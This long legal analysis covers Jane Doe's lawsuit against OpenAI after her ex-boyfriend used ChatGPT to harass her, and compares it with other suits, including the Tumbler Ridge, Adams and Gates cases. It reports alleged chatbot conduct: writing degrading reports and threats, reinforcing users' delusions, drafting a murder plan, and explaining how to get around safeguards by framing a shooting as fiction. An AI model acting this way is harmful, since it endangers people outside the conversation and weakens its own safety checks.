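A California judge deciding whether to grant a TRO considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how the harm she would suffer without the order compares with the harm it would do to the defendant. The stronger she is on one factor, the less she has to show on the other.

Edelson PC takes this test from two cases. In *Church of Christ in Hollywood v. Superior Court* (2002), a church wanted to keep a disruptive former member off its property. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), the California Supreme Court upheld an order that kept schools open after a district ran out of money. The application omits *Butt*'s requirement that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction have some possibility of winning her case, however badly she needs the injunction.

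Doe's evidence of harm was serious. Court rules require someone seeking an emergency order to prove the danger with sworn testimony from personal knowledge, and Doe had heard the voicemails and read the texts herself. But the last threat she described was from January 6, and the user had spent most of the time since then in custody. Her lawyers told Volokh that the user contacted her immediately after his release. That would have been the best evidence of immediate danger, but she did not include it in the declaration she signed a day after the release order. Her lawyers may have told Kahn about it at the hearing.

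The application is less convincing on how the user's account made Doe less safe, because locking him out of ChatGPT would not stop him from going to her home. Edelson PC called it "a certainty" that he would go straight back to ChatGPT, which is a reasonable guess about a man who claimed thousands of hours of use.

The suspension did OpenAI almost no harm. The test, as the application states it, compares Doe's harm with the defendant's. The user is not a defendant, so his loss counts only if the judge decides to consider it. A plaintiff who obtains an injunction normally also has to post a bond to compensate the restrained party if the order turns out to be wrong. Doe asked Kahn to waive the bond, but even if Kahn had refused, the money would have protected OpenAI, not the user.

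Because the harms were so uneven, Doe needed only a modest chance of winning, and her negligence argument about the November report was probably enough. The order is therefore weak evidence of how she would do at trial. Neither Bloomberg Government nor Volokh reports Kahn's reasons.

California judges are also more cautious about orders that require a defendant to do something new than about orders that keep things as they are. The suspension was already in place, so continuing it was the easiest part of the application to grant. Alerting Doe, other people and the police would have required new action. Handing over the logs was also new, but Kahn could treat them as evidence that OpenAI would probably have to produce later anyway.

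### The free speech objection

Before the hearing, Volokh pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* that Doe's lawyers had not discussed how the order would affect the user's ability to write with ChatGPT. OpenAI raised the issue in court, according to Volokh's later post on the blog, which relies on his research assistant's notes from the hearing. The company told Kahn that *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 US Supreme Court decision, was controlling. It argued that barring the user from using ChatGPT for any purpose was far too broad, because he might simply want to look things up.

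North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that children could join. Lester Packingham was convicted under that law for a Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket. All eight justices who took part voted to overturn his conviction. Justice Kennedy wrote that a state could forbid specific conduct, such as contacting a child online, but could not bar people from sites that many relied on for news, job advertisements and debate. He also found it troubling that the law applied to people who had completed their sentences.

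The user has a better argument than Packingham in one respect, because no court has convicted him in this affair. The criminal court dismissed his charges and ordered his release, so he was not on probation or parole in that case. In other respects *Packingham* is a poor fit. The statute covered about 20,000 people whatever they did online, while Kahn's order covered one man, and Doe had evidence that he had used this particular tool to harass her. ChatGPT is also mainly a source of answers and help with writing, rather than a place where people talk to one another. Barthold argues that the First Amendment protects access to it too, because people have a right to receive information regardless of where it comes from.

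Volokh also cited two cases in which governments acted against speech through someone else. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that this was censorship even though the commission had banned nothing. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. The Court unanimously allowed the suit to go ahead.

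Doe might argue that OpenAI, as a private company, can ban anyone it likes, and Volokh agrees that it can. But under these cases, when a judge orders the ban, the government is restricting the user's speech and needs a justification that OpenAI would not.

Neither *Vullo* nor *Bantam Books* helps much in assessing Kahn's order. The regulator in *Vullo* allegedly wanted to punish an opinion, whereas Kahn's order did not depend on the user's opinions about Doe or anything else. *Bantam Books* is closer because the publishers had no notice or hearing before a Rhode Island commission put their titles on its list of objectionable publications. However, the commission acted without a judge's approval, which Doe needed.

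*Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), which Volokh does not mention, may be a bigger problem for Doe. Officials in a Maryland town obtained a ten-day order against further rallies by a white supremacist group without telling the group they were going to court. The Supreme Court held the order invalid because the officials had not shown that they were unable to notify the group. The Court reasoned that a judge who hears only one side is likely to write an order that is too broad. Doe notified OpenAI, which argued against her, but neither report of the hearing mentions notice to the user. OpenAI had his email address and could have passed on an invitation to respond before May 6. Doe's lawyers would have had a serious reason to oppose that, since they feared that learning about the case would feed his belief in a conspiracy.

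### How good the replies are

Doe's best reply is that the user was dangerous. Volokh himself thinks an emergency order of this kind might be justifiable, especially when a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously mentally ill. Here, a court had found the user mentally incompetent but never determined whether he had committed a crime. Volokh also notes that the state can limit the speech of people it has jailed or committed to an institution, though he doubts that a judge can impose such limits in a separate case where the person isn't heard. The user's release had weakened that basis for the order too by April 13.

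The order's short duration helps Doe, because twenty-three days without ChatGPT is a minor hardship for most people. A preliminary injunction could last until the end of the case, possibly years, and a longer ban is harder to justify without hearing from the user.

The order was narrow in that it applied to one man and one company's products, and he could still use email, social media or another chatbot. But that argument also works against Doe, because the easier it was for him to switch to Gemini or Claude, the less the order protected her. Within ChatGPT, the ban was total. A narrower order might have blocked only conversations about Doe, but the user could have evaded it by using a different name for her, so OpenAI may have had no reliable way to carry it out.

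Volokh asks whether a court could likewise order Google to cut off someone's Gmail account because he had probably misused it for crimes. That would be much harder to defend, because people need email to deal with employers, doctors and courts. Gmail also only delivers what its users write, whereas Doe alleges that ChatGPT wrote the harassing material itself.

A final reply is that the user never had a right to his account. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a version of OpenAI's terms for other countries that reserves the right to ban people whose use could harm "anyone else". If the terms for American users are similar, Kahn took from the user only the chance that OpenAI would let him back in within 23 days. That would make his practical loss small, though it does not answer the constitutional objection. OpenAI was also in an awkward position, because it was defending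 the speech rights of a man it had itself locked out.

In an earlier case in the same court, the speaker could defend himself. In October 2024 a man suing as John Doe sued the publishing platform Substack over a police report that the writer Jack Poulson had posted there, then sought an emergency order to have it removed. Another defendant, Amazon Web Services, called the proposed order an "unconstitutional prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before a court has decided whether it is unlawful, in its *Opposition to Plaintiff's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). Substack (2024) added that the plaintiff had waited more than a year after the post to sue.

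Jane Doe's application is stronger on urgency because she filed two days after the release order. It also did not ask OpenAI to take down anything the user had already published. But Poulson was a defendant and could argue for his own article, while the user had to rely on OpenAI, whose interests differed from his.

### A restraining order against the user himself

Most stalking victims seek protection through a restraining order against the stalker, not a lawsuit against a software company. California's Domestic Violence Prevention Act covers former partners whether or not they lived together, and emails attached to Doe's declaration suggest that she and the user did. Doe already had an Emergency Protective Order, which a judge can issue at any hour at a police officer's request, but these orders last no more than about a week.

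The next step under that law is a temporary order, which a judge can grant without hearing from the person it restrains. It normally lasts about three weeks. The person seeking the order must then have the papers delivered to the restrained person, who can testify and call witnesses at the hearing. If the judge finds past abuse, a longer order can last up to five years, and the protected person can ask to renew it.

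A restraining order would answer most of Volokh's concern about the absent user. It would also address far more of what Doe fears, with protections that locking his ChatGPT account does not provide. The judge could forbid threats, impersonation and any contact with her, including through other people. That would cover the spoofed company email and the encoded message to her family. The user could not legally own a gun while the order lasted, and violating it would be a crime.

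Such orders can restrict speech, within limits. In *Marriage of Evilsizor and Sweeney* (2015), an appeals court upheld an order that barred a husband from spreading the contents of his wife's phone. In *Molinaro v. Molinaro* (2019), another appeals court struck down a ban on a husband posting anything about his divorce on Facebook, because it covered too much harmless speech. An order against sending out psychological reports about Doe would be much closer to the one in *Evilsizor*.

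An order of protection against the user would have practical weaknesses, though. A man who believes that powerful people are plotting against him might ignore a judge. Doe would have to find him to deliver the papers, and a court that doubted his ability to understand the case might need to appoint someone to represent his interests. Suspending his account doesn't require his cooperation. The two measures therefore complement each other, and Doe's lawyers seem to have intended both, since they wrote that they needed the chat logs partly to help her obtain "an additional order of protection". If she obtained one, she could send it to OpenAI, which could then ban him without an order from Kahn.

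### Handing over the chat logs

The logs may matter more to the lawsuit than the suspension, because they could settle many of the disputed facts. They also contain months of a mentally ill man's private conversations, probably including details about his health and his four children, and he had no chance to object.

The Stored Communications Act may be an obstacle. This 1986 federal law limits when companies can reveal the content of messages they hold for customers, and it has no exception for ordinary civil lawsuits. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court relied on it to stop Apple from obtaining emails that might have identified the source of a leak. If the Act covers ChatGPT conversations, Kahn had no power to order OpenAI to give them to Doe's lawyers without the consent of someone entitled to give it.

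The Act does let the police obtain such content with a warrant. Stanford CIS (2025), a center for internet law, describes what may have been the first known warrant for ChatGPT data. Investigators had two distinctive prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and wanted the user's identity, other prompts and payment details. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet. The Act also lets a company go to the authorities on its own if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Whatever the Act means for Doe's access to the logs, it would not have prevented OpenAI from reporting such an emergency to the police.

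Whether the Act applies depends on what kind of service ChatGPT is. The Act protects two kinds:

- *Electronic communication services* let people send and receive messages. ChatGPT fits this poorly, since the user was not writing to another person. OpenAI looks more like the recipient of his messages than their carrier, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure.
- *Remote computing services* store or process data for the public. This sounds more like ChatGPT, but the protection applies only if the company has no authority to look at the content for other purposes. OpenAI scans conversations for violations of its rules, which is how it came to flag this user, and it trains models on many of them.

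In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta had lost the Act's protection because they use customers' content for their own business. The same reasoning would probably apply to OpenAI, but the California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. Kahn's order was probably compatible with the Act, though the point was arguable. Edelson PC did not mention the Act in its application, and neither report of the hearing says whether OpenAI raised it.

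California's constitution also gives the user a right to privacy that applies against companies as well as the government. In *Valley Bank of Nevada v. Superior Court* (1975), the state's Supreme Court held that a bank must take reasonable steps to notify a customer before it discloses his financial information in someone else's lawsuit, so that he can object. Chatbot conversations can be more intimate than bank statements. Giving the user this notice by April 17 would have been difficult but possible.

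OpenAI had recently lost a privacy argument over a much larger disclosure. In a copyright suit by newspaper companies, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs and refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). To protect users' privacy, she relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order limiting what the newspapers could do with the logs. Only a protective order could work in Doe's case, because Doe's lawyers already knew whose conversations they were getting.

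Sending the logs to Doe's lawyers instead of to Doe gives the user some protection. But she wanted the logs to plan her security and to go to the police and prosecutors, and her lawyers could hardly help with either if they could tell no one what the logs contained. A reasonable compromise would let the lawyers share anything about threats or about Doe and require them to keep the rest confidential. It is unclear whether Kahn set any such terms.

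### Doe's pseudonym

People who sue in California normally have to use their own names. Before a plaintiff can use a pseudonym, a judge should hold a hearing and find that an interest such as her safety outweighs the public's right to know who is using its courts. Doe's lawyers said they would file a motion for permission to use a pseudonym once OpenAI appeared in the case.

Volokh has written four articles on pseudonyms, according to his Stanford Law School profile, *Eugene Volokh*, and has opposed their use in other suits. He asked Doe's lawyers why she was using one and published their answer in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* They told him it would probably be temporary. Doe had hired armed guards, and her lawyers expected the police to arrest her ex-boyfriend soon. They feared that if he saw his own name in public before then, it would reinforce his delusions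 and make him more likely to hurt her or someone else.

Volokh was not sure this justified even a temporary pseudonym. A plaintiff can hide her name from people who might attack her if they learned it, but the user already knows who Doe is. Volokh cited *Roe v. Smith* (2025), in which a California appeals court rejected the same argument from plaintiffs who were afraid of the defendants. He also thought the user would probably hear about the case from the news, and that Doe could use her own name while leaving his out.

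He is right that a pseudonym can't hide Doe from her ex-boyfriend. But her lawyers worried mainly about publishing the ex-boyfriend's name, and publishing hers would lead to it. The many people who had received his reports could have identified him as soon as they saw who was suing. There is also a privacy argument that her lawyers did not make to Volokh. Their filings quote reports that call her abusive and give her failing grades for character. If she had to sue under her real name, anyone who searched for it might find those filings, and the lawsuit would spread the material she is suing over.

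California law may offer her a simpler way to use a pseudonym. Stalking victims can join Safe at Home, a state program that keeps their addresses confidential, and active participants may use a pseudonym in civil cases. Doe's lawyers do not say whether she has joined.

OpenAI could oppose Doe's pseudonym. *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that two companies that run the chatbot Grok asked a judge to make a woman suing over deepfakes use her real name, even though she already had permission to use a pseudonym. OpenAI has less to gain from doing this, since it already knows who Doe is and so the pseudonym does not hamper its defense. Trying to expose a stalking victim would also look terrible.

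Volokh expected the delay to last a few weeks and decided not to object, but he said he might if it went on longer. On May 27, more than six weeks after the hearing, Edelson PC was still calling the plaintiff Jane Doe.

### What happened on May 6 and afterward

There appears to be no public report of the May 6 hearing. Kahn may have granted a preliminary injunction, refused one or postponed the decision, or the two sides may have reached an agreement that made a ruling unnecessary. It is also unclear whether OpenAI delivered the chat logs on time, whether a judge ruled on the pseudonym, and whether the police arrested the user again, as Doe's lawyers expected.

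Her lawyers' publications do not show what the logs contain. Edelson PC's May 27 overview of its AI cases describes the suit without mentioning the suspension, the logs or the hearing. In an undated summary of its AI work, the firm says that the user had ChatGPT "draft threatening communications", which goes further than anything Doe swore to in April. But the firm attributes this to the complaint, so it is not evidence about the logs. The firm's silence about the logs does not mean that it found them unhelpful, because a protective order would prevent it from discussing them.

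If no injunction followed, the legal bar on restoring the user's accounts ended on May 6. OpenAI could still have kept him out under its own rules, and it had a strong reason to, since it was already being sued over the last time it let him back in. If OpenAI also obeyed the order on the logs, then since April Doe's lawyers have had the evidence they lacked when they wrote the complaint.

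## Later rulings and other suits by people harmed by a ChatGPT user

The temporary order of April 13 remains the latest reported ruling in Doe's case. OpenAI has since faced dozens of suits over people killed or injured by a ChatGPT user. These suits matter to Doe because a judge in one of them may decide before her own judge does whether OpenAI owes a duty to non-users. As of early December 2026, no judge in these suits appears to have ruled on duty, on whether ChatGPT is a product, or on free speech.

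### Where Doe's case stands

Public reports mention no demurrer, amended complaint, settlement or trial date. OpenAI's deadline to respond would normally have passed by early summer, so the company has probably either filed a response that went unreported or agreed with Doe's lawyers to extend the deadline. Her case is easy to confuse with another *Doe v. OpenAI*, a federal class action of October 13 over children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) includes that class action in a list of new suits.

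Her case could still join the other ChatGPT suits in California's courts. When similar suits are pending in several counties, the courts can put one judge in charge of them, which saves work and avoids conflicting rulings. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy approved this for twelve suits from four counties. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over them. In August he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

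Murphy signed his order two months before Doe sued, and there is no sign that anyone has added her case to the coordinated suits since. The lawyers who asked for coordination described their cases as involving "consumers injured or killed through use" of ChatGPT, which does not fit Doe. But Murphy included the suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, a non-user whose son killed her, so being a non-user would not keep Doe out.

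The two sides would probably disagree about whether Doe should join the coordinated cases. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and Adams's estate, both clients of Edelson PC, opposed it. Joining could give Doe access to shared evidence about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, but it could also delay her case, since Murphy paused all disputes over the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. Her best evidence, about the reinstatement and her November report, would overlap little with the evidence in most of the other cases, which concern suicide or self-harm. Even if she stays out, a published appeal decision in the coordinated cases would bind the trial judge in hers.

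### How the suits compare

| Suit | What OpenAI allegedly knew | Was the victim identifiable? | Injury | Claims | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doe | It flagged and banned the user, reinstated him, then received her report | Yes, she gave OpenAI her name | Distress, damaged reputation, lost income | Negligence, product liability, UCL | Temporary order |
| Adams's estate | No flag or warning reported | From the chats, which allegedly concerned her | Death | Negligence, product liability, UCL, wrongful death | Coordinated with other state cases |
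| Tumbler Ridge | It flagged and banned the shooter; reviewers allegedly wanted to alert the police | Unclear | Eight deaths, severe injuries | Negligence, product liability, UCL, wrongful death, aiding and abetting | Most chat logs to become public |
| Florida State | No flag reported; OpenAI says it could not have known | No sign of it | Deaths and injuries | Not fully reported; the parties dispute a duty to warn | None reported |
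| James Gates | No flag or warning reported | From the chats, which allegedly included a plan to kill him | Poisoning, which he survived | Nine causes of action | None reported |

Doe is the only plaintiff in these suits known to have reported the user to OpenAI before suing. Her case is weaker on injury, because the other suits mostly concern deaths and physical harm. Some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs witnessed the shooting. If they sue only for emotional distress, the judge will have to decide whether that is enough, and the ruling may be useful in Doe's case. But a gunman in their school put them in physical danger, so if the law requires that, they could qualify where Doe may not.

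### Two suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly confirmed his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. The two estates have sued separately, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. First County Bank is suing in San Francisco Superior Court as executor of the estate of Adams, a non-user. Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in the same city about three weeks after the bank did.

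Doe's law firm, Edelson, also represents the bank and calls the bank's suit the first wrongful death case to link a chatbot to a homicide (Edelson, 2026). Unlike Doe, the bank also sued Microsoft.

The Adams suit most closely matches Doe's theory that GPT-4o's design was defective, because it involves the same model, a man with similar fears, and a woman whom the chatbot allegedly helped him see as an enemy. If Schulman lets the bank's design claim go ahead, Doe's lawyers will cite his ruling. A ruling against the bank would hurt Doe less if it was based on what OpenAI knew, because she could answer that OpenAI had flagged her ex-boyfriend in August and heard from her in November. There is no report that OpenAI had flagged Soelberg's account or that anyone had complained about him.

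The federal court issued the only reported ruling on how the two suits relate. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because the bank's was already under way. Federal judges can defer to a similar state case, but only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state cases would settle everything in the federal one, and wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

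In his five-page decision, Seeborg ruled only that two courts could hear the two suits at the same time. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg or his mother a duty, or whether ChatGPT is a product. The Courthouse News headline, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, makes the decision sound like a bigger defeat for OpenAI than it was.

One of his reasons that does matter to Doe is that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about violence toward others. Doe therefore needs to show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make a user more dangerous to someone else. Evidence that it knew some users were suicidal would not be enough on its own.

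### The flagged account at Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. The first seven suits followed on April 29 in federal court in San Francisco. According to Michigan Public (2026), they accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the authorities and of supplying a defective chatbot that neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help.

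Thirty more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province itself sued OpenAI later that month (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits.

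The plaintiffs' strongest evidence concerns what OpenAI's staff knew. In June 2025, the company's monitoring system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar then opened another account and kept using ChatGPT.

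If the allegation about the two reviewers is true, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a kind of evidence that Doe lacks, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the person who reinstated her ex-boyfriend saw any danger. But Doe's theory would require less of the company. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025, and a ban is what Doe asked for in November. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should also have called the police. A court could reject a duty to call the police and still hold that a company has to be careful about reopening an account, or about leaving one open after a victim reports it.

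The second account weakens Doe's case on causation. OpenAI can argue that it shows a determined user will come back, so banning her ex-boyfriend in November might have achieved little. She can reply that OpenAI is responsible for how easily banned users return.

The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting, a claim Doe did not make. In California, this claim generally requires actual knowledge of the other person's wrongdoing and substantial help or encouragement. Doe would have difficulty proving this for most of 2025. The claim is more plausible for any reports ChatGPT wrote after November 13, although an unread complaint may not amount to actual knowledge.

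#### Where the suits belong

OpenAI first argued that the cases should be heard in Canada. In September it said that they involve British Columbia's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care, and that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs.

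No ruling on this has been reported. If OpenAI wins, Doe will lose the chance of an early decision on whether California law requires the company to protect people from its users. The argument would not work against Doe, because she lives in San Francisco and sued there.

#### No duty to warn, and freedom of speech

On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits on the further grounds that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes the motion and the arguments it answers.

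One of the plaintiffs, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on the *Tarasoff* rule about therapists and dangerous patients. He argued that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

That is true, but the California statute on dangerous patients mainly limits when therapists are liable. A company outside the statute cannot claim that protection, though a plaintiff must still persuade the court that the company owed a duty. The reply is also slightly awkward for OpenAI in Doe's case, since she accuses it of practicing psychology without a license. OpenAI would say that it was not practicing psychology.

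The speech defense applies directly to the Tumbler Ridge allegation that ChatGPT should have challenged the shooter. It is weak against the allegation that OpenAI's leaders refused to call the police, because that decision did not depend on ChatGPT expressing anything. If the judge treats the two allegations differently, Doe can ask for the reinstatement and the November report to be treated like the refusal to call the police.

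#### The order on the chat logs

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of Van Rootselaar's conversations released on December 8 but withheld those about making weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Many of the conversations due for release had already appeared in the press. *Mother Jones* had reported that ChatGPT called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. If the logs match that report, the plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT made the shooter more dangerous, in addition to arguing that OpenAI failed to stop her.

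The order concerns secrecy and does not decide the question of duty. But Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the federal Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding makes it easier to defend Judge Kahn's order that OpenAI give Doe's lawyers her ex-boyfriend's chats, because the Act was the most serious obstacle to that order. The finding does not bind a state judge, however, and a company that explains its case better might get a different result.

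Doe will probably find it harder to make her ex-boyfriend's logs public. Van Rootselaar is dead, and Corley noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, but Doe's ex-boyfriend is alive and could object. His logs probably also contain material about Doe that she would rather keep private.

### When OpenAI alerts the police

In August 2025, two days before it banned Doe's ex-boyfriend, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The post helps Doe because it shows that OpenAI already knew some users were dangerous to other people. Seeborg considered that knowledge separate from knowledge about suicide.

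OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar's account fell below its threshold for notifying the police. It lowered that threshold after the shooting. In a February 26, 2026 letter, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible because a person planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, method and date. It said it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. It also promised direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

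The letter and the apology are publicly damaging, but their legal value is limited because a company can regret a decision that the law allowed it to make. California also bars using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so a jury may not hear about the new policy, at least on that question.

The change probably would not have helped Doe much. Both versions of the policy concern physical violence, and her November email mentioned no threat of it. A reviewer who investigated her report might have found something worse, such as a real plan behind the title "Violence list expansion". But OpenAI would have had to examine the account in response to her email, and the police-referral policy does not specify when it must do that.

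### The Florida State suits

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University test whether OpenAI can be liable if it had no warning about a particular user. The plaintiffs include a widow and Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman whom the gunman injured (DeBois, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*, 2026). Gourley sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

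OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss at least one of the suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The first argument is much stronger here than in Doe's case, because there is no public report that OpenAI had flagged the gunman's account. OpenAI could not credibly make that argument about the user in Doe's case, because it had banned him and Doe had written to the company.

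A ruling for OpenAI could still weaken Doe's case. If the court applies Florida law, it will use a test that is fairly generous to plaintiffs, under which a person who creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally owes a duty to those inside it. If the court finds that ChatGPT's design creates no duty even under that test, Doe will find it harder to argue in California that GPT-4o's design alone created one. She would then have to rely more on what OpenAI knew about her ex-boyfriend.

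### James Gates and the alleged poisoning

James Gates, like Doe, sued over a partner's use of ChatGPT. He alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced. It then allegedly wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him and get away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Gates survived the alleged 2025 poisoning.

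Reports disagree about when he sued. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) gives a date in early November and reports nine causes of action. But Bernard and Hendrix had already listed his complaint on October 18, with a filing date of October 14, so the October date is right for the original suit. The later report may refer to a new version of the complaint.

Gates has a simpler argument about causation than Doe does. If ChatGPT wrote a murder plan and his wife followed it, its output is directly connected to a physical injury. Doe can make a similar argument about the psychological reports, but not about the threats. Doe has the simpler argument about notice, because there is no report that anyone told OpenAI about Gates's wife.

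His case also exposes a problem with one of the safer designs Doe proposes, in which ChatGPT would challenge a user's unsupported claims about a partner. Many people who tell a chatbot that their partner is abusive are telling the truth, and a chatbot that routinely doubted them could keep them in danger. A rule against writing murder plans would not create that risk. A rule against issuing a clinical score for someone's ex-girlfriend would not either, which gives Doe another reason to concentrate on the reports.

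Gates sued in San Francisco Superior Court with help from Tech Justice Law, which expects his case to join the coordinated ones. Schulman would then have at least two suits over harm to people other than the user, and would be more likely to have to decide what OpenAI owes such people. He could do so before any judge rules on the issue in Doe's case.

### Suits by state governments

Before the September filings, plaintiffs had brought more than 30 suits against AI companies over harm to or by chatbot users, by NPR's count in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. A federal judge later returned that case to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). This was another ruling that decided only where a case would be heard. Eight more states sued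 OpenAI on October 14.

The states' suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, and some of their examples involve paranoia and delusions. The suits will not compensate Doe, but they could help her indirectly if the states obtain internal records about GPT-4o's effects and those records become public.

### Laws and bills on liability

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is the statute most directly relevant to these cases. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not avoid liability for the reports about Doe by arguing that GPT-4o invented the accusations on its own.

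AB 316 creates no duty of care and does not make a chatbot a product. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault. Under the law, OpenAI can still argue that Doe's ex-boyfriend chose to harass her, which will be its main argument. The events of 2025 came before the law took effect, so the parties could also dispute whether it applies at all.

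Another California law in force since January, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, whether or not they used the chatbot. But the procedure is meant to keep users from harming themselves, and the law would not have required OpenAI to answer a stalking victim. OpenAI would probably also deny that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

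A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, could help Doe more. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. OpenAI could then no longer argue that ChatGPT is not a product, but Doe would still have to prove a defect and causation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

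In April 2026, around the time Doe sued, OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes if they publish safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting falls far below that threshold, so the bill as proposed would not protect OpenAI in any of the suits described here, including Doe's.
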